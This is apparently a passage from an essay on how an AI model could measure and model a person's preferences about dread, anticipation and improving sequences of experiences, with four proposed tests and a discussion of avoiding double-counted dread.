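The first test compares the patient's forecast of how she will feel during the wait with her reports during it. Her phone prompts her for these reports at random times, without mentioning the dentist, since that would remind her. In the example, choosing today was right if the wait lowers her mood by at least 0.1 a day compared with ordinary days. One patient's reports may be too noisy to show this. Kumar and colleagues couldn't firmly establish a small change in people's moods even with a large phone study. The assistant would probably have to combine reports from many similar patients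 and assign some of their dates at random, because people who choose early dates may be more anxious anyway.

The second test hides the schedule from the person. Suppose a woman agrees to let an assistant plan her next ten lunches without telling her what they will be, so she can't look forward to a particular one. If she wants the best lunch last only when she will see the plan, she probably wants it there for the anticipation. If she wants it last even when the plan is hidden, she may expect contrast or good memories, or value improvement in itself. The assistant can randomize the order and check whether her reports during and after the ten days vary with it. Hiding the schedule is less suitable for painful events, because not knowing the date can make dread worse.

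In the third test, the assistant asks her over several months to choose between orderings, price them and plan a series from scratch, then checks whether one set of preferences predicts all her answers.

The fourth test offers her the choice again after she has tried both options. Memory can mislead her, as it misled the students in the cold-water trials, so the assistant should ask her to choose twice, once from memory and once after reading her own reports.

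The four views predict different results:

| View | Reports during the wait | Hidden schedule | Varied questions | Choice after reading her reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation is pleasant or painful | Strong enough to justify the choice | Preference disappears | Answers agree | Stays the same |
| Improvement is good in itself | May show no effect | Preference remains | Answers agree | Stays the same |
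| People mispredict their feelings | Weaker than she forecast | Depends on what she mispredicts | Answers agree | Changes |
| The question creates the preference | No consistent link with her answers | Depends on the wording | Answers conflict | Depends on the wording |

No single test can show why a person prefers experiences to improve over time. If she keeps that preference when the schedule is hidden from her, she could value improvement itself or expect a contrast that she won't feel, and only her reports of her experience can distinguish the two. Whatever she reports, someone who follows a rule of getting bad things over with will look like someone who values improvement. The assistant can ask whether she would keep the rule if it had greater disadvantages for her.

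### What to do with the results

If a patient's reports show enough distress to justify an early date, the assistant should book one, but it should accept extra pain or expense only up to the amount of distress she avoids. If the event is a pleasure, the assistant should also tell her the date early.

If she feels much less than she expected, the assistant should show her the difference and let her choose again. It should base its own suggestions on the level she reports. In the example, it should recommend the later date, because 0.05 a day is less than the break-even figure of 0.1. It shouldn't move the appointment without telling her, because its measurements may have missed something she cares about. It should also take into account any worry that remains after she has seen the evidence.

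If a woman wants a series of experiences to improve even when she won't know in advance that it will, and even after reading that improving series felt no better than others, she seems to value the shape of the series itself. The assistant can represent this with a history-dependent reward, weighted by how much she would give up to get such a series. It should apply the reward only to the kinds of series she had in mind. If she wants her career to improve over time, for example, the assistant should not infer that she wants her best lunch saved for Friday.

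If her answers keep changing with the question, the assistant shouldn't store any of them as her preference. It can choose the order based on cost, convenience and the feelings she reports, and ask her again if the order matters a lot. It should also keep separate records for different kinds of events, because she may feel real dread before a filling but have no settled view about the order of two dinners.

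### Counting dread only once

A learner that combines choices with reports can easily count the same feeling twice. Suppose it infers from the patient's choices that each day of waiting adds 0.3 units of dread, and her reports confirm this. Waiting ten days for a pain of 9 then causes 12 units of suffering in total. If the learner adds the dread it inferred from her choices to the dread she reports, it gets 15. Given a choice between a pain of 14 today and a pain of 9 in ten days, it will book today and cause her 2 extra units of suffering.

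A learner that adds Loewenstein and Prelec's β for improvement to reports from each moment also counts some feelings twice, because β partly reflects savoring and contrast, which the reports already include. Only the part of the preference for improvement that remains when the schedule is hidden from the person, and after she has read her own reports, is a separate value. Adding a traveler's star rating to reports made during the holiday also causes double counting, because the rating partly reflects enjoyment the traveler has already reported.

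The opposite mistake is to leave dread out, as a clinic would if it collected pain scores only during treatment. A learner with only these scores must estimate dread from another source. If the patient's choices are the only other source, it should allow for the chance that her forecast was wrong. Once it has her reports for the whole period from the day she books, it should drop that estimate.
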